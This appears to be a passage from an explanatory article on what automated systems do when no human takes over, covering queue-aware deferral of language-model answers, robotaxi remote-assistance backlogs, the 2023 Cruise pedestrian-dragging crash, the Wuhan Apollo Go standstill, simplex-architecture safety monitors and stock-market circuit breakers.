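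A second method adjusts the threshold to the length of the queue. Under the ordinary deferral rule, a referral costs the same however busy the experts are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the cost of waiting. In their system, a language model answers questions, and the system either releases each answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts. The threshold is

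τ(b) = 1 − M(b) / c

where b is the number of questions already waiting, c is the cost of an error, and M(b) is the full cost of adding one more question, including the extra delay it causes.

Take the costs from the earlier example of deferral, 1,000 for an error and 50 for a referral. Suppose also that each waiting question costs 5 a minute and that the expert needs two minutes for each. If the queue is empty, a referral adds two minutes of waiting, so it costs 50 + 10 = 60 and the threshold is 0.94. If 20 questions are waiting, it makes the queue one question longer for 42 minutes, so it costs 50 + 210 = 260 and the threshold falls to 0.74. An answer with 80% confidence would go to the expert when the queue was empty, but not when 20 questions were waiting. (The full method also allows for questions that arrive later, which raises the cost of a referral further.)

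The system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It gets this data only from the questions it refers, once an expert has answered them. Saketos and colleagues therefore give it pessimistic initial estimates, so that it refers more questions until it has evidence that the model's answers are reliable. Otherwise, it might overestimate the model's accuracy early on, stop referring questions and never collect the data needed to correct the estimate.

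One test used 50,000 queries drawn from a set of medical exam questions. Accounting for the queue did not help when the experts answered each question before the next could arrive. When the experts were slower, it brought performance much closer to that of a rule that knew the model's accuracy from the start.

The method is a clear improvement for a help desk or a clinic with steady demand. But it assumes that questions come independently from a distribution that does not change, and that the experts are always right. A blackout breaks the first assumption because requests arrive together and the model's accuracy may also change. As the queue grew, the method would lower its threshold and let the model decide more cases, relying on accuracy measured under ordinary conditions.

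Neither method decides which request an operator should answer first. In San Francisco, the order may have mattered as much as the number of requests. If one stalled car is holding up four others, answering it first may free all five in 30 seconds, while answering the car at the back of the line frees none. A request from a car blocking a fire station should be answered before either. To choose the order, an operator needs a map of the whole fleet as well as the camera images from one car.

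### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began sending all its cars information about regional power failures so they could cross intersections with dark traffic signals "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for emergency services.

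If this kind of change cut the requests in the invented example from four an hour per moving car to 1.5, the 800 cars would send 1,200 an hour, the most that ten operators can answer. Any further reduction would leave some slack, and the company would not have to hire anybody.

The loss of safety may also be small. Waymo's cars send some requests even when they could confidently proceed, so many of the confirmations were probably redundant. Operators' answers are sometimes wrong, as the school bus incident showed, and a car that waits in a junction for permission is also a hazard.

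But some of the requests may have been necessary. A junction with dark signals may also have a police officer directing traffic by hand, or a driver who ignores the four-way stop. The 7,000 successful crossings are only moderate evidence that cars can manage without help. Even if none led to a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the collision rate of 3/7,000, or about one in 2,300 crossings. Waymo did not say how many of the crossings a person had confirmed, so the evidence for unassisted crossings is weaker still.

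The change is also less suited to other kinds of emergency, since information about power cuts will not help a car that is unsure because of smoke, flood water or a collapsed building. Keeping confirmations for these situations could lead to another backlog after an earthquake, but removing them would turn off the handover in the cases where people most want it.

Requests that arrive together are often about the same thing, so one answer could cover many of them. If 500 cars asked about dark traffic signals, an experienced operator could look at several junctions, decide whether cars may treat them as four-way stops, and send the answer to the whole fleet. The operator could withdraw the permission if conditions changed. A person would still make the decision, but a mistake would affect every car, so the operator should get a second opinion and take more than 30 seconds to decide.

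A company can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox says in its reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. In the example, ten operators can support about 300 moving cars during the outage, whatever the company does. If it acts in the first few minutes, it can send most of the other 500 to parking spaces, but if it waits, they will stop wherever they were when they asked for help.

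## What the system does when nobody takes over

The person meant to take over may be asleep, busy with another request, or unreachable because the network is down, so the system needs an automatic fallback. A system that reads mammograms can leave the exam in the queue, but a moving car has to respond immediately and may have to rely on the same software that just had difficulty.

### Coming to a stop

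Most cars stop if nobody takes over. SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal-risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that brings the car to this state is a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that "minimal-risk condition" is misleading because the definition does not require the remaining risk to be as low as possible.

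Under UN Regulation 157, the manoeuvre for a car with a driver goes roughly like this:

1. The driver has not responded to the takeover request for at least ten seconds, so the car switches on its hazard lights and begins to slow down.
2. It normally stays in its lane and brakes at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but leaves following drivers time to react.
3. If the driver takes over, the manoeuvre ends.
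4. Otherwise the car comes to a standstill.

A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. If it first kept its speed through the ten-second takeover request, it would travel more than half a kilometre in total.

A driverless car has nobody on board to wait for, so its fallback can depend on what still works. The robotaxi company Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors, graded faults in five "degraded states". A filing by Cruise (2024) describes them:

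| State | Condition of the car | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Carries on until the end of its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
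| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A more serious fault may leave the car stopped in a more dangerous place. A car that stops in its lane on a fast road may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing is in even more danger. Pulling over avoids these dangers, but the car has to keep moving to do it, which is safe only if it has correctly interpreted its surroundings.

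### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

One of Cruise's cars pulled over in San Francisco with a pedestrian underneath it. The company commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. Koopman combined their findings into a timeline, which the table shortens:

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | A woman entered the crosswalk ahead, against the signal |
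| −2.9 s | A Nissan in the next lane, driven by a person, hit her |
| −0.78 s | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and registered a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 s | It stopped |
| 1.83 s | It moved off again to pull over, dragging her along |
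| Within 5 s | Remote staff connected while the car was still moving |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, and it began to stop |
| 8.8 s | It came to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Exponent identified two errors behind the second movement. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find an acceptable place to stop. If either the classification or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

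The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, which gave nobody time to intervene. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if that blocked traffic. His argument is convincing because clearing the lane a minute earlier would have achieved little. He suspects that Cruise's designers favoured pulling over quickly because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets.

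The software never recognised that someone was under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. The car stopped because of a much simpler measurement, which showed that one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. Without that measurement, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event, and used the term "insane hypothetical". The chain of events was unusual, but nobody had to foresee it to write a rule that a car must not move after hitting an unidentified object until a person has looked. Such a rule would cover many accidents that nobody can imagine in detail beforehand.

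Koopman recommends assuming that the two reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company commissioned them and Exponent's is heavily redacted. The reports' account of the second movement is still credible, because it reflects badly on the company. NHTSA says Cruise's first two crash reports to the agency left that movement out. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine over its reporting, according to the US Department of Justice.

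NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. The company has since closed, so the updated software has no long record on public roads.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Standing still can also be dangerous when many cars do it at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, central China. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, describes passengers who could open the doors but were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

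Police said nobody was hurt. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says there were no accidents either, but a Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions.

The police described the cause only as a "system failure". Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed any details by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu had still not disclosed any by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) covered the service's partial return.

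A lost connection is the most common explanation. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that a recorded message in one car mentioned a "network issue", and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the more likely cause. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that either a communication fault or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop". The Chinese commentary states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud and carried out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but it cites no official finding.

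If that explanation is right, the lost connection triggered the fallback that stopped the cars and also made it impossible for remote staff to help them move. Waymo's cars, by contrast, stalled in the San Francisco blackout because their requests went to too few people.

China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and resumed after an industry-wide safety review. According to the commentary, a draft national standard would require cars to respond sensibly on their own when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would reduce the risk of another mass standstill, but it would also leave more decisions to the software when nobody can correct them.

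### Aircraft and power grids

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. On Air France 447, the flight computers switched to a simpler mode that still needed a pilot. It passed on the pilots' commands but no longer prevented a stall. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020, works without a pilot. If the pilot of a small aircraft stops responding, or a passenger presses a button, it chooses an airport, flies there and lands. The nearest equivalent to a minimal-risk condition is to be stopped on a runway. That runway may be half an hour away, and Autoland needs a working engine and instruments to reach it.

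A power grid can't pause either, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and a large drop can damage equipment or make more power stations disconnect. To keep the rest of the grid running, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers when the frequency falls below set limits. This happens too fast for a person to approve it.

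On 9 August 2019, Great Britain lost several sources of generation within moments, and the grid's frequency fell from the normal 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz. The grid's fallback worked as intended: relays disconnected about a million customers, and the rest of the grid survived. But the fallback on some commuter trains around London made the disruption worse. It shut the trains down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and many then needed a technician to restart them, which left passengers stranded for hours.

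### The simplex architecture

The relays have no model of what went wrong. They measure the frequency and act when it leaves a safe range. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general form of this idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His simplex architecture has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which engineers cannot prove to be safe
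- a simple safety controller, which performs less well but which they can verify
- a monitor, which switches from the first to the second before the system gets into a state from which the second could no longer recover

Sha's example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. The aircraft could benefit from the new controller as long as it stayed within the conditions that the old one could handle.

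Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and have since applied it to deep learning. It is one kind of run-time assurance, which checks a system while it operates instead of relying only on tests beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the main reason for using it with learned systems: no evidence gathered during design can guarantee that a system will encounter only what its designers anticipated.

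### A truck near a loading dock

Suppose a learned controller drives a small warehouse truck at 3 m/s towards the open edge of a loading dock. The safety controller's only action is to brake at 2 m/s² until the truck stops. Ten times a second, the monitor checks the truck's speed v using a wheel sensor and its distance d from the edge using beacons on the walls.

At each check, the monitor assumes the worst, that the learned controller will accelerate at its maximum of 2 m/s² until the next check. The truck can still stop in time if

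d ≥ (0.1v + 0.01) + (v + 0.2)² / 4

The first bracket is the distance, in metres, the truck would cover before the next check. The last term is the braking distance from the speed it would have reached by then. At 3 m/s, the two add up to 0.31 + 2.56 = 2.87 metres. The safe envelope is the set of all combinations of speed and distance that satisfy the condition.

1. When the truck is 3.0 metres from the edge, the condition holds, and the learned controller keeps driving.
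2. A tenth of a second later, the truck is 2.7 metres from the edge. The condition no longer holds, so the monitor switches to the safety controller.
3. Braking from 3 m/s takes 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres. The truck stops 0.45 metres from the edge.

The learned controller may have driven towards the edge because it misclassified a wet, reflective yard outside as more warehouse floor. It might have been 99% confident, in which case a confidence threshold would not have caught the error. The monitor can catch such errors because it doesn't use the controller's confidence. Cruise's wheel-speed check worked in a similar way, although it came too late to prevent the dragging.

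The truck's fallback is to stop before it hands control to a person, so nobody has to react within seconds. The person can then take as long as they need to find out what happened.

This kind of monitor works only when something simpler than the learned model can measure the danger, as with speed, distance, pressure or frequency. It can't catch a missed cancer, because no simple and reliable measurement shows whether a mammogram contains one, which is why the model is needed.

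### Where the envelope fails

The calculation for the truck assumes that its brakes slow it at 2 m/s². If spilled oil reduces this to 1 m/s², the truck needs 4.5 metres to stop but has only 2.7. It goes over the edge at about 1.9 m/s, even though the monitor and the safety controller both did exactly what engineers had verified.

Engineers could plan for oil on the floor by assuming weaker brakes. The monitor would then have to switch at 5.43 metres instead of 2.87, which would stop the truck needlessly on most days. Those extra stops are reasonable if they protect against a grey swan such as a slippery floor. But no margin can protect against every false assumption. The beacons might be in the wrong place after building work, or the dock might have a second edge that nobody entered into the system. A black swan may violate an assumption that the engineers did not know they had made.

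On a public road, the monitor also needs the positions of other people, which usually come from learned perception software. If the monitor and the driving system use the same software, both will miss any pedestrian that the software misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the simplex idea to perception, points out that duplicating a system does not protect it from design faults that the copies share, and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect a solid object without identifying it, so a monitor can brake for an object that the learned model doesn't recognise. But lidar did not give Cruise's software the woman's position, because the car's body largely hid her from the sensor.

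It can also be difficult to prove in advance that the safety controller works. The proof is easy for a car braking in a straight line, but not for several aircraft avoiding one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. The safety controller has to propose a complete plan that leads to safety. If the plan passes the check, the system stores it and may proceed. If not, the system follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee still depends on the check's equations accurately describing how the aircraft move.

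*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the safety controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. The paper's version can return control to the learned controller and retrain it on what went wrong, so a brief alarm no longer means poor performance for the rest of a mission. However, as with the Cruise car, someone or something has to establish that moving again is safe.

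### Circuit breakers in the stock market

Stock exchanges use a fallback whose main purpose is to give people time. After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers. Under the current rules, they compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its closing value on the previous day:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
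|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

After 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall halts trading. Like a simplex monitor, a circuit breaker responds to the state of the system, in this case the market, so it works even if every trading program has high confidence. It is also easier to apply than a fallback in a car, because stopping a car can cause a collision. A halt does hurt people who need to sell, since they have to wait while the news may get worse.

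The 7% breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. These were the first market-wide halts since 1997.

| Date | Start of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index closed below the 7% mark on three of the four days, so the halts did not end the falls, but they were not meant to. The index never reached the 13% level. A working group of the exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed trading. Its members had an interest in defending the system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts.

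Critics argue that circuit breakers can cause the panic they are meant to stop. If the index has fallen 6%, a trader who may need cash has a reason to sell before trading stops at 7%. When many traders do this, they push the index to the limit faster, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how a breaker can lower prices and increase volatility as the market approaches the limit. The working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020.

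China fared much worse in January 2016. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour. After the pause, the loss reached 7% in only a minute or two. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, after four days of trading.

This looks like a magnet effect, but prices were already falling for other reasons, and some of the second drop might have happened anyway. The gap between the limits probably mattered, because a pause doesn't give people time to think if they are more worried about the next one. A Chinese trader who missed the first chance to sell had only two more percentage points before the market closed for the day, while an American trader has 13 points between the first halt and the closure.
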